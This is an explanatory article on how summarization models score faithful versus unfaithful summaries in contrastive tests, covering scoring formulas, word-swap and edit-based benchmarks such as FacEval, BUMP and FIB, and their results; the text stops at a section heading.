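# When summarization models give unfaithful summaries a higher probability than human-written ones

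## How a summarizer scores a summary it did not write

Automatic summarization uses a computer to condense a document into a short text that keeps its main points. Modern summarizers are neural networks trained on large collections of documents and human-written summaries. They write fluently but also make mistakes, such as crediting an action to the wrong person or adding a date that isn't in the document.

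A network of this kind can also assign a probability to any text as a summary of a given document, including texts it would be very unlikely to generate. Researchers can therefore test whether it gives a correct summary of a document a higher probability than a wrong one. Kumar and Cheung (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Neural Abstractive Summarizers using Contrastive Examples*, ran the first such test and found, for most documents, at least one wrong summary that outscored the human-written one. Later results are more mixed and vary with the network, the kind of error, and the formula that turns probabilities into a score.

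### Probability, token by token

A summarizer processes a summary from left to right as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the document and the summary so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To write a summary, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again, until the network produces an end marker. This type of model is called a conditional language model because each prediction of the next token depends on the document.

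Scoring a finished text takes the same steps without the picking. The researcher feeds in the text token by token and reads off the probability that the network gave to whichever token actually comes next. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole summary. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, write it like this, with $x$ for the document and $y$ for a summary of $T$ tokens:

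$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the summary tokens before position $t$. Suppose a network gives the words "Germany", "beat" and "Argentina" the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 in turn. Their product is 0.04. For longer texts such products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.92 = −3.22. This sum, called the log-likelihood, is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text.

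Training follows almost the same routine. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes a summarizer trained by maximum likelihood. At each training step, the network receives the previous word of the human summary, even if it would have written a different one, and the training procedure raises the probability of the human's next word. So a contrastive test, which compares the scores of two fixed texts, uses the network in a way it was already used many times during training.

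In many of these tests the wrong summary is the human one with a single word changed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, give the example of a chat about a birthday present for a man who watches a lot of military films. The correct summary contains "He likes military", the altered one "He hates military". Both texts are identical up to "He", so when one subtracts one log-likelihood from the other, everything up to that point cancels. If the changed word stands at position $k$ and $y'$ is the altered summary, what remains is

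$$\log p(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x) - \log p(y'_k \mid y_{<k}, x) \; + \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \big[ \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y'_{<t}, x) \big]$$

This assumes that each of the two words is one token. If not, the sum runs over words. The probabilities can differ at the changed word and at every later token, because the later text is the same but the context before it is not. For example, "military" may have a different probability after "likes" than after "hates". A wrong word can therefore lower the summary's probability where it appears, but later tokens can make up some of that loss if the rest of the sentence happens to fit the wrong word well.

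How far the effect of a swapped word extends depends on the network's design. The early summarizer in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015) uses only the previous five words of the summary as context when it scores each word, so a swap can change the scores of only the swapped word and the five words after it. In a network that uses all the preceding text, the effect can extend to the end of the summary.

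### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if everything in it can be inferred from the document. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) apply this definition strictly in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*. One article they use is about a woman's fall from Peveril Point. Peveril Point is a cliff, but a summary that said she fell from "a cliff" would count as unfaithful because a reader could not infer that from the article.

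Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divide unfaithful content into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error distorts the source. In their example, a system summarizing an article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London referred to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say that he had held it. An extrinsic error adds information that is not in the source. For example, the human-written summary of the same article dates the election to 2016, which is true but appears nowhere in the article.

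Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count against a summary. Maynez and colleagues themselves accept such additions if they make the summary better. The strict definition, which counts them against the summary, is easier to use in a contrastive test because an annotator needs only the document to apply it. But it creates a problem with the gold summaries, the human-written summaries that serve as the correct answers.

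Four datasets recur in the tests. Gigaword is a news archive from which Rush and colleagues took about four million pairs, each an article's first sentence and its headline. CNN/DailyMail has news articles averaging 781 tokens, with summaries averaging about 56. XSum, introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with the one-sentence introduction a journalist wrote for it. SAMSum, from *SAMSum Corpus* (Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues, 2019), has 16,369 messenger-style chats that linguists made up, each with one human-written summary.

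The gold summaries differ in how closely they follow the source. In XSum, 83% of the two-word sequences in the summaries do not occur in the article, against about 54% in CNN and DailyMail. XSum is therefore more abstractive, meaning its summaries use new words, while CNN and DailyMail are better suited to extractive methods, which copy sentences from the document. A journalist's introduction also tends to contain facts that the article body leaves out. When Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 XSum gold summaries, 76.9% contained something the article did not support, mostly additions. In SAMSum, Wang and colleagues found factual errors in about 17% of a sample of 150 human summaries. A model is not necessarily wrong to score such a gold summary below another text, so careful testers check the gold summaries first.

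Text copied word for word from an article can still mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, describe a system that took the fragments "More than 200 climbers have died" and "to clean up the trash" from an article about a clean-up expedition on Mount Everest. Placed side by side, they imply that the climbers died cleaning, but in the article they died trying to reach the summit. Of 1,600 extractive summaries in the study, 30.3% had a problem of this general kind. Most of these would still count as faithful under the strict definition, since they only left a pronoun without a referent or gave an unbalanced impression. False references appeared in 3.9% of the 1,600 summaries, and false connections, like the one about the climbers, appeared in 1.1%.

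### Four ways to compute the score

The probability of a text depends on much besides its faithfulness. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues analyze the same problem for grammar in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025). The language model GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues conclude that one should compare only sentences with nearly the same message, because no single probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

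Contrastive tests can follow this advice only partly. They compare summaries of the same document, but a faithful and an unfaithful summary have to differ in message, and the false message may be the more ordinary thing to write. Researchers have tried different formulas to correct for this and for length, and Tam and colleagues compare four of them.

The simplest is the log-likelihood itself:

$$\mathrm{LL}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

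Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so short texts have an advantage. The length-normalized log-likelihood removes it by taking the average per token:

$$\mathrm{LL}_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{1}{T} \, \mathrm{LL}(y)$$

Wang and colleagues divide by $T^{\alpha}$, which gives the same formula at their default of $\alpha = 1$. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* reports that on multiple-choice tests, dividing by length often overcorrects, producing a bias towards longer answers. The average also depends on how each model splits text into tokens, so EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* recommends dividing by the number of bytes when comparing different models.

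Pointwise mutual information (PMI) deals with texts that are probable whatever the document says:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The second term is the log-likelihood of the summary without the document. It is high for a bland sentence that would fit many articles, and subtracting it removes that advantage. The difference is how much the document raised the summary's log-probability. Van der Poel and colleagues trained a separate language model to compute the second term.

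The last score, length-normalized PMI, applies both corrections:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{1}{T} \big[ \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) \big]$$

Tam and colleagues made this their default because it separated faithful from unfaithful summaries best overall, though not for every kind of wrong summary. (The formula in their paper has the logarithm outside the sum over tokens. It belongs inside.)

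### A worked example

The choice of formula can determine which summary scores highest, as in the following example with invented numbers. A document has a faithful gold summary and two unfaithful alternatives. One is short and uses new words. The other is longer and consists of text copied from the document, like the line about the climbers.

| Summary | Tokens | LL with document | LL without document | LL per token | PMI | PMI per token |
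|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 10 | −20 | −45 | −2.0 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Short, unfaithful | 8 | −18 | −30 | −2.25 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Copied, unfaithful | 20 | −10 | −80 | −0.5 | 70 | 3.5 |

The short summary has a raw log-likelihood of −18 and the gold summary −20, so the short one is about seven times as probable. But it is also two tokens shorter, and the gold summary scores higher per token. PMI widens the gold summary's lead because the document adds 25 to the gold summary's log-likelihood and only 12 to that of the short summary, which was fairly probable even without the document. A researcher who used only raw log-likelihood would report a failure that the other three formulas do not show.

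The copied summary beats the gold one on all four scores. Given the document, its tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of about 61%, against 14% for the gold summary, because the next word is easy to predict after the first few copied ones. Some summarizers are built to copy. The network of See and colleagues computes a word's probability as a mixture of generating it from the vocabulary and copying it from the document. PMI does not help against a copied text, and in this example it makes matters worse. The long copied passage is very improbable without the document, so the measured gain from the document is enormous. All four formulas measure how predictable the summary's words are, and copied words are highly predictable even when their arrangement misleads.

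### Winning a pair and winning them all

Most studies report pairwise accuracy, the share of gold-contrastive pairs in which the gold summary scores higher. In the example, it is zero out of two on raw log-likelihood and one out of two on each of the other scores. Random guessing would average 50%. Studies differ slightly in how they count. Tam and colleagues pool all pairs, which gives more weight to documents with many contrastive summaries, while Wang and colleagues calculate the share for each document and then average the results.

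A stricter measure is whether the gold summary scores higher than every contrastive summary of its document. Kumar and Cheung report both measures, calling a pair "dodged" if the gold summary scores higher and a document "escaped" if the gold summary scores higher in all its pairs. The two rates can differ widely. Kumar and Cheung used roughly fifty contrastive summaries per document. If a gold summary had a 96% chance of scoring higher in each of fifty comparisons, and the comparisons were independent (they are not), it would score higher in all fifty only 13% of the time. Random scoring would rank it first in about one in 51 documents. So the same model can be accurately described as "usually" ranking the correct summary higher or as "usually" ranking some wrong summary higher.

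### Why not just read what the model writes?

In most evaluations of summarizers, the model writes a summary and someone checks it. That summary is only one of a huge number the model could have written, and it depends on the search procedure as well as on the model's probabilities. No program can go through all possible summaries to find the most probable one, so systems rely on shortcuts such as beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial summaries at each step. Checking a faithful output also can't reveal whether an unfaithful summary was almost as probable. Scoring fixed texts avoids the search and examines the model's distribution directly. It also lets researchers test every model on the same pairs of summaries.

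The method does not measure how often a model makes errors in actual use, because a model can rank the gold summary above a contrastive one and still write a third text that is wrong. The gold summary in the example has a log-likelihood of −20, so a program drawing tokens at random from the model's distribution would write exactly that text about once in 485 million attempts. Such low probabilities are normal because different wordings of the same idea have to share a limited amount of probability, as Holtzman and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021).

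One can also ask a large language model which summary is correct, but its answer may not match the probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in six models, on tasks such as choosing the more plausible word or the more grammatical sentence. Reading the probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking or better, and the less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Direct measurement requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing them for arbitrary tokens in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

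## Tests that alter human-written summaries by rule

A contrastive test requires many wrong summaries, and the easiest way to get them is to have a program alter good ones. The program can swap two words or insert a "not" thousands of times without anyone reading the results, so some will be gibberish and a few will still be correct. Kumar and Cheung built their test this way, so how much their finding proves depends on how many of their altered summaries were both readable and wrong.

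### Swapping words of the same kind

In 2019 researchers compared summarizers mostly by ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words, so it does not change when two words in a summary are swapped. Kumar and Cheung wanted to know whether systems with high ROUGE scores had learned anything about which word belongs where.

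Their program starts with a parser, which labels every word with its part of speech and links it to the word it depends on. The program then makes one change per summary, either swapping two words of the gold summary or replacing one of them with a word from the source. The two words must be the same part of speech (noun, verb, adjective or preposition), which gives eight rules in all. A second program corrects the ending when a singular noun replaces a plural one or a verb needs another form. If a proper noun has an article, the article moves with it. The program exchanges two prepositions only if the words they depend on match.

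One source sentence is about a cargo plane whose rear door flew open 33,000 feet above Congo. The gold headline is "Passengers fall from plane over Congo; death toll unclear". Swapping the prepositions gives "Passengers fall over plane from Congo; death toll unclear". Kumar and Cheung expected such swaps to be difficult because every word in the altered headline could appear in a good one.

Kumar and Cheung added restrictions to exclude swaps that would leave the summary faithful. The program doesn't swap two words separated by "and", "or" or a comma, since "France and Germany" means the same as "Germany and France". For swaps from the source, it also compares the two words on either side of each candidate and rejects the swap if at least 65% of these neighbors are the same. These restrictions don't rule out synonyms. Kumar and Cheung's example of the noun rule has "sides" in the source and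 "combatants" in the gold summary, which could refer to the same people in a report on a war.

The program made 509,000 contrastive summaries for 10,000 Gigaword headlines (about 51 per document) and 563,000 for 11,490 CNN/DailyMail summaries (about 49 per document). The score was the plain log-likelihood. A swap barely changes the number of words, so correcting for length would have made little difference.

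### Three systems

Kumar and Cheung tested three summarizers. They ran ABS+, a headline generator by Rush and colleagues, on Gigaword. GTP is the copying network of See and colleagues. FAS, by Yen-Chun Chen and Mohit Bansal, picks out the most important sentences of an article and then rewrites each one separately with a network much like GTP. GTP and FAS were both trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on articles from the same collection.

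| System | Dataset | Pairs in which gold scored higher | Documents in which gold outscored every rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTP | CNN/DailyMail | 96.3% | 29.8% |
| FAS | CNN/DailyMail | 92.9% | 12.2% |
| ABS+ | Gigaword | 48.6% | 10.8% |

By the first measure GTP and FAS did well and ABS+ did slightly worse than a coin. By the second, all three gave some altered summary a higher probability than the human one in at least 70% of documents. The results for the eight rules show where GTP and FAS lost their pairs:

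| Change | GTP | FAS | ABS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nouns of the summary | 98.8% | 96.5% | 49.5% |
| Two prepositions of the summary | 97.8% | 96.9% | 55.4% |
| Two verbs of the summary | 99.0% | 98.5% | 48.7% |
| Two adjectives of the summary | 97.8% | 95.6% | 55.7% |
| Noun from the source | 94.3% | 88.5% | 47.9% |
| Preposition from the source | 92.0% | 88.2% | 50.1% |
| Verb from the source | 94.9% | 91.9% | 50.2% |
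| Adjective from the source | 92.6% | 87.2% | 49.7% |

Replacing a summary word with one from the source caused GTP and FAS several times as many failures as swapping two words inside the summary. Kumar and Cheung suggest that the networks had learned well how summary words go together but did not generalize to words from outside the summary. There may be a simpler explanation, which is that a swap puts two words in the wrong place, each of which lowers the summary's probability, while a replacement puts in only one. GTP also reserves part of its probability for copying, and a word from the source can receive some of it.

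Copying probably explains much of GTP's high score too. See and colleagues found that 35% of the sentences in its output were copied whole from the article, compared with 1.3% in the human summaries. When a gold summary follows the article's wording, a swap interrupts a run of copied words, and a model that tends to continue such runs gives the replacement a low probability, whether or not it makes the sentence false. Kumar and Cheung themselves suspect that GTP's tendency to copy made the altered summaries easy to detect. Swaps alone can't show whether a model is sensitive to factual errors or to any departure from the article's wording. Telling these apart requires paraphrases that keep the meaning as a control.

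ABS+ is an older and cruder design. Besides using only the previous five words as context, it represents the source as a weighted average of word vectors, each blended with its neighbors. This average preserves which words occur in the sentence much better than who did what to whom. Rush and colleagues noticed the resulting errors in its headlines. In one source sentence, the White House warned Iran after a report by the UN's nuclear watchdog, but in the ABS+ headline, the watchdog issued the warning.

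The plus sign in ABS+ stands for a few extra features that adjust the score when words and word sequences match the source. With these features, 91.5% of the words in the system's headlines came from the source sentence, compared with 45.6% in human headlines. So an altered headline could score higher simply because it contains a word from the source. Kumar and Cheung's formula includes only the network's probabilities, and they do not mention whether their ABS+ scores include the extra features.

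Even so, 48.6% is a strange result. Rush and colleagues measured a perplexity of 27 for the underlying network, which means that its uncertainty about the next headline word was about the same as in a choice among 27 equally likely words. Yet its failures include scoring "Asian markets fall after big drop on street wall" higher than the same headline with "wall street", a phrase that appears in the source sentence and must be common in four million news headlines. Kumar and Cheung don't report testing an ordinary language model on the same pairs, which would have shown whether the problem was the network or the way they scored it.

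### Failures gather in the same documents

The number of rivals explains only part of the gap between the two measures. If GTP's failures fell on pairs at random, the gold summary would beat all 49 rivals with probability

$$0.963^{49} \approx 0.16$$

The same calculation gives about 3% for FAS ($0.929^{49}$) and practically zero for ABS+ ($0.486^{51} \approx 10^{-16}$). The observed rates were 29.8%, 12.2% and 10.8%, so the failures are concentrated in some documents rather than spread randomly across all of them.

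For ABS+, comparing the result with zero exaggerates the effect. Every altered headline for a document is compared with the same gold headline, so a gold headline with a very high score beats them all, even if the scores are random. Random scores would put the gold headline first in about 2% of documents, and the observed 10.8% is five times that. Some of the difference may come from short headlines, which have fewer rivals because they give the program fewer words to swap.

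A single improbable word in the gold summary likely explains the clustering. Suppose the human writer chose a word to which the network gives a probability of 0.001, and the source contains several nouns to which it would give 0.01 in that position. Substituting any of those nouns raises the log-likelihood at that position by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so several altered summaries can outscore the gold one because of the same word. Changes elsewhere in the summary don't get this advantage because they leave the improbable word in place.

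From the reported rates one can also work out how badly the gold summaries lost. GTP lost 3.7% of its pairs, or about 1.8 per document. Since all of these fell in 70.2% of the documents, a gold summary that lost at all was behind about 2.6 of its 49 rivals. For FAS the figure is about 4 of 49. For ABS+, if one ignores the differences in the number of rivals, it is about 29 of 51. This agrees with the ranks that Kumar and Cheung plot, in which almost all gold summaries stand above eighth place under GTP and many are below twentieth under ABS+. (They put the lowest possible rank at around 500,000, the number of altered summaries in a whole dataset. By their own definition of rank it is about 50.)

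The document measure also depends heavily on how many altered summaries the experimenter makes. With ten per document instead of 49, drawn at random from the same pool, GTP's gold summaries would have ranked first in at least 69% of documents, and the same network's failure would have looked much smaller.

The abstract of the 2019 paper concludes that the systems "fail to understand the source text, in a majority of the cases". That is true if each document counts as a case and a system fails to understand a document when it gives the altered summary a higher probability in even one pair out of fifty. If each pair counts as a case, it is true only of ABS+, and barely. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), which Cheung co-authored, cites the finding as showing that summarizers often give a higher likelihood to altered summaries that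 are inconsistent with the source. "Often" is fair for ABS+ but somewhat strong for the other two systems. "Inconsistent with the source" is more doubtful, because many of the altered summaries had a different fault.

### Wrong facts or bad wording

Kumar and Cheung had one annotator check 200 altered headlines that had outscored the gold headline under ABS+, with equal numbers from each of the eight rules. The annotator found a factual discrepancy in 43.5% of them and a readability problem in 49.5%. At least one of the two was present in 93%, which is the sum of those figures, so no headline had both problems and 7% had neither.

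Half of the failures in the sample involved faulty language. One published example reads "Business strike launch leaders in Panama's free zone by James", and another ends in "restoring traffic traffic". A summarizer that prefers these has a serious defect, but readers are unlikely to believe something false because of it. An example from the other group is a headline about the South Korean city of Incheon's plan to rebuild its Chinatown with money from China. The program replaced "Chinese investment" with "Chinese tourism", producing a headline that reads well but says something the source does not.

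If the annotated sample is typical, false headlines that outscored the gold one made up about 22% of all ABS+ pairs (43.5% of the 51.4% that it ranked wrongly). These data don't show how accurately ABS+ ranks fluent but false headlines, because the annotator saw only headlines that had outscored the gold one, and the number of false headlines that ABS+ correctly scored lower is unknown.

Removing the 7% without a fault from the lost pairs, and none from the won pairs, would raise the pair rate of ABS+ only from 48.6% to about 50%. Faultless alterations could matter much more for GTP and FAS, where the test had no human check. If 2% of the altered CNN/DailyMail summaries were just as good as the gold summaries, a perfect model might rank half of that 2% higher than the gold summary. It would then lose only 1% of its pairs, but it would rank the gold summary above all 49 altered ones in only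 about 61% of documents ($0.99^{49}$). Faultless alterations could account for some unknown part of the 70% of documents in which GTP "failed".

Some gold headlines contain material that is not in the source text, which is only the first sentence of the article. Two of the six published examples end in a reporter's byline, "by James" and "by Laurent". Rush and colleagues print a test headline about two American soldiers killed in Iraq that adds the death toll for December, which the first sentence does not give. In a swap test, the altered headline usually contains the same unsupported material as the original, so it cancels out. But a swap that happens to remove this material can make the headline more faithful than the original.

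Later work with a stronger network also found that probability does not penalize some kinds of bad text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged human summaries from CNN/DailyMail by rule and compared average scores before and after. One score was BARTScore, the log-probability that the pretrained network BART gives a text. Cutting summaries short or adding repetition should have lowered their BARTScore given the article, but did not. A shortened or repetitive summary can still be faithful, since everything in it follows from the article, so a test of faithfulness should exclude these changes.

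### Who said what to whom

Wang and colleagues came closer to this in FacEval, their test for chat summaries. They first studied the errors that real systems make, collecting the human summary and the outputs of four systems for each of 150 SAMSum chats. At least two people checked each of the 750 summaries, and a third settled disagreements. Each system made factual errors in between 36% and 50% of its summaries. Three of the systems extended BART with components for dialogue, such as tracking which expressions refer to the same person. Their error rates were all about ten percentage points higher than plain BART's.

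The most common errors were naming the wrong person as the subject or object of an action and getting details such as a date or place wrong. In one chat, a grandmother named Winnie tells Freddie "Nanna has broken her leg", meaning herself. One system wrote that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg. A news reporter would normally make clear who is who, but a reader of the chat has to work it out from a few informal lines.

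FacEval imitates the observed errors with six kinds of edits. It can swap speakers' names, or replace a named entity, pronoun, date or number with another of the same type from the chat. It can also negate a statement by adding "not" or "n't" after an auxiliary verb, or remove an existing negation. Most of these edits leave the grammar intact. If Jonathan replaces Fiona in a sentence, the sentence is as fluent as before, and a model can find the error only by using the chat. None of the edits imitates invented events, which the human checkers also found.

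The correct side of each comparison also has more than one text. Wang and colleagues sent the human summary through Google's translation service into another language and back, which produces a paraphrase, and they applied the edits to the paraphrases as well as to the original. Every correct summary then competes with every wrong one from the same chat. If chat $i$ has $M$ correct summaries $S_m$ and $N$ wrong ones $\hat{S}_n$, the share of comparisons that a model gets right by length-normalized log-likelihood is

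$$a_i = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (m, n) \text{ with } \mathrm{LL}_{\text{norm}}(S_m) > \mathrm{LL}_{\text{norm}}(\hat{S}_n)}{M \times N}$$

For example, a chat with two correct and ten wrong summaries has twenty comparisons. The model's FacEval score is the average of $a_i$ over all chats.

The 819 test chats produced 9,472 wrong summaries. Wang and colleagues scored them with two sizes of BART and two of T5, another pretrained network, all trained further on SAMSum:

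| Edit | Wrong summaries | BART-large | BART-base | T5-base | T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3,094 | 89.03% | 87.73% | 86.81% | 82.09% |
| Pronoun | 2,990 | 89.08% | 89.43% | 88.27% | 85.94% |
| Speaker | 2,100 | 84.19% | 79.46% | 79.92% | 69.68% |
| Entity | 643 | 89.46% | 89.96% | 90.71% | 87.17% |
| Date | 547 | 84.22% | 82.50% | 84.90% | 79.88% |
| Number | 98 | 68.37% | 68.63% | 67.75% | 62.96% |
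| All | 9,472 | 86.87% | 85.73% | 85.32% | 79.87% |

The four networks failed to give the correct summary the higher score in 13% to 20% of comparisons. Speaker swaps were the hardest of the three frequent edits for every network. T5-small, with 60 million parameters, missed about 30% of them, and BART-large, with 400 million, missed about 16%. Number swaps look harder still, but there were only 98 examples, so an accuracy of 68% has a standard error of about five points. Wang and colleagues conclude from the totals that larger networks are more faithful. The gap between the two T5 networks supports this, but the gap between the two BART networks is only about one point and could easily be chance.

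The totals give a lot of weight to negation and pronoun errors, which account for 64% of the wrong summaries, although the systems' usual mistakes were wrong persons and wrong details. The row for speaker swaps is probably the most relevant to real use, because it matches a frequent error and the model can't rely on bad grammar to detect it.

None of these newer networks does better than GTP's 96%, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. Chat summaries copy less, so an edit interrupts a run of copied words less often. The paraphrases also make the test harder, because a back-translated summary can be correct but a little stilted, while its rival may be the smooth original with a wrong name in it. A model that gives higher probability to natural wording will then rank the incorrect summary higher for a reason unrelated to facts. In the 2019 test, bad wording was mostly in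 the incorrect summary, but here it may be in the correct one. Wang and colleagues give one figure for original and back-translated summaries together, which doesn't show how much this matters.

Because the length correction averages log-likelihood over tokens, adding "not" to a summary raises its score if the "not" is more predictable than the summary's average token. Suppose a summary of 25 tokens has a log-likelihood of −40, an average of −1.6. If the added "not" has a log-likelihood of −1.2 and nothing else changes, the total falls to −41.2 but the average over 26 tokens rises to about −1.58. The false summary then gets a higher score than the true one even though it is less probable. Removing such a "not" has the reverse effect.

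About 17% of the human summaries also contain errors, though some are only typing mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that one person wrote each SAMSum summary and nobody verified it. If a reference mixes up two speakers, a speaker swap may correct it, and the test then counts the model as wrong for scoring the true version higher. If BART-large's comparisons were no better than chance, at 50%, in 17% of the chats, it would need about 94% in the remaining chats to reach its total of 86.87%. The real effect must be a good deal smaller, because most edits to a faulty summary add a second error.

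### Does the test rank models correctly?

Wang and colleagues also checked whether FacEval ranks better models above worse ones. Too few models had been ranked by humans, so they trained models whose order they thought they knew. They trained 20 versions of each of the four networks on between 5% and 100% of the training data, and another 21 on data in which a growing share of the examples, from none to all, was replaced with corrupted ones. This produced eight series, with 164 models in total. For each series, they computed Spearman's rank correlation (scaled so that 100 means complete agreement) between the expected order and the order by FacEval score. The average was 96.27, higher than for any other method they tried.

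The corrupted training examples were made with the same edits as the test. The program took a chat, swapped its names, pronouns or dates or changed its negations, and used the chat and its corrupted copy as a training pair. A model trained on many such pairs learns to write swapped names where the source has the right ones, so one could have roughly predicted, without running FacEval, that it would give swapped names a high probability there.

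Averaging the four networks separately for the two ways of making models worse gives a clearer picture:

| Method | Models with less data | Models with corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| FacEval | 92.7 | 99.8 |
| Classifier trained on the same edits | 76.6 | 98.4 |
| Entailment check | 63.6 | 90.2 |
| ROUGE-2 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| BERTScore | 94.8 | 93.6 |

ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences shared with the human summary, and BERTScore compares the two texts by the similarity of their word vectors. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but both ordered the models trained on less data slightly better than FacEval did. FacEval's lead comes entirely from the corrupted series. The classifier, which also learned from these edits, improves on that series in the same way.

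Shared edits may not be the only reason. The entailment check uses a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That network was not trained on the edits, but the check also did much better on the corrupted series. Wang and colleagues argue that corrupting the data mainly damages factual accuracy and leaves fluency mostly intact, which would help any method that checks facts. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 99.8 is due to it. A test using a different set of errors would have shown this.

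FacEval often ranks models poorly when its score covers only one kind of edit. On the corrupted series, the correlation was almost perfect for speaker swaps, at 99.87 or 100, but for date swaps it was −21, 1, −4 and −12. Models trained on increasingly corrupted chats did not become worse at telling a right date from a wrong one, so a FacEval score for dates alone is a poor guide to how damaged a model is. Wang and colleagues point out that such errors take many forms and are harder to simulate.

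### When people make the edits

A person can edit a summary to make it false but keep it readable. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to do this with summaries from CNN/DailyMail. Each worker introduced one error with as small a change as possible, for instance by changing "homegrown players" to "foreign players" in a summary about English football clubs. For 100 articles, the workers had to produce an assigned error type, out of seven in all, and for another 100 they could choose freely. This produced 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. Manual edits have flaws too. In 16% of the edits with an assigned error type, the worker introduced a different type, and one worker wrote "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods".

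Ma and colleagues used the pairs to compare twelve automatic measures of summary quality, including several designed to detect unfaithful text. BARTScore and CoCo, which both use a language model's probabilities, most reliably scored the altered summary below its original. CoCo compares the probability of a summary given the full article with its probability when the relevant parts of the article are removed. Methods that ask and answer questions about the summary, or check whether it follows from the article, were less reliable. Probability did much better in this test, which used a later network and cleaner edits, than in the one from 2019. However, all the measures, including those based on probability, had difficulty with errors made from information in the article, such as a figure that belongs to something else.

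The same two measures did poorly at telling faithful from unfaithful summaries across different articles, and no measure did very well. Ma and colleagues report a 50–70% chance that a random faithful summary scores above a random unfaithful one, where guessing gives 50%. An incorrect summary of a simple story can be more probable than a correct summary of a complicated one. Comparing two versions of the same summary removes this difference between stories, which is a large part of why a score can do well on contrastive tests and still be useless as a general fact checker.

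These tests use edited summaries in place of the mistakes that summarizers make on their own, and there is evidence that the two differ. Cao and colleagues trained a network to repair summaries with swapped entities, numbers, dates and pronouns, using edits adapted from FactCC, a fact checker for summaries. The network restored the original wording in 62% of 5,780 summaries altered in this way, but it repaired only 11 of 62 unfaithful summaries written by real systems. Current summarizers also give the human edits collected by Ma and colleagues a lower probability than their own errors. A model can therefore pass a test made of edits and still give a high probability to its own mistakes.

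## Tests that use errors made by real summarizers

Researchers can also collect summaries that actual systems wrote, rather than edit good ones, then have people find the unfaithful summaries and pair each with a faithful summary of the same article. Tam and colleagues did this in 2022 for the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark (FIB), which they revised in 2023. They report that large language models, scored by length-normalized pointwise mutual information (PMI), usually rate the faithful summary higher on XSum articles but rarely on CNN/DailyMail, where the unfaithful summaries consist of text copied from the article. When scored by plain log-likelihood, each of the 23 models they tested rated the unfaithful summary higher in more than half of the XSum pairs.

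### Building the pairs

FIB covers 500 articles from XSum and 100 from CNN/DailyMail. Four of the researchers labelled summaries as faithful or unfaithful, with two people labelling each summary. The two agreed 91.3% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They accepted inferences that need only common sense, but not those that need outside knowledge, such as the capital of a country or the rules of a sport.

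Most of the journalists' summaries in XSum failed this check. The researchers edited them with as few changes as possible, usually by removing or changing a phrase that the article didn't support. About 90% of the gold summaries for XSum are edited versions, compared with about 30% for CNN/DailyMail. One XSum summary placed a missing climber on Vietnam's "highest mountain", and the edited version just has "a mountain". Another described a five-year-old girl found with her dead father in a car that had been in a ditch for some time, and its edited version is just "A girl has been found in a crashed car." The gold summaries in FIB are therefore more reliable than those in earlier tests, but many are also vaguer than what a journalist would write.

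Seven summarizers trained on XSum each generated one summary for each of the 500 articles. They were three versions of BART, two of PEGASUS (a network pretrained for summarization), one of T5 and a small version of the language model BLOOM. Of these 3,500 summaries, 3,124 (89%) were unfaithful, and each was paired with the gold summary of its article. For CNN/DailyMail, Tam and colleagues used the output of 15 extractive systems, with labels from Zhang and colleagues. This gave 457 pairs for 96 articles. The other four articles had no pairs because every system's summary of them was faithful.

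Tam and colleagues then had 23 language models, with 1 billion to 176 billion parameters, score the pairs. Seventeen belong to the GPT, OPT and BLOOM families, which had no special training in summarization. The other six are based on Google's T5. Two of these, the T5-LM-Adapt models, also had no such training. The other four, two versions each of T0 and FLAN-T5, were trained on many tasks, including summarizing XSum and CNN/DailyMail articles.

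### The published result

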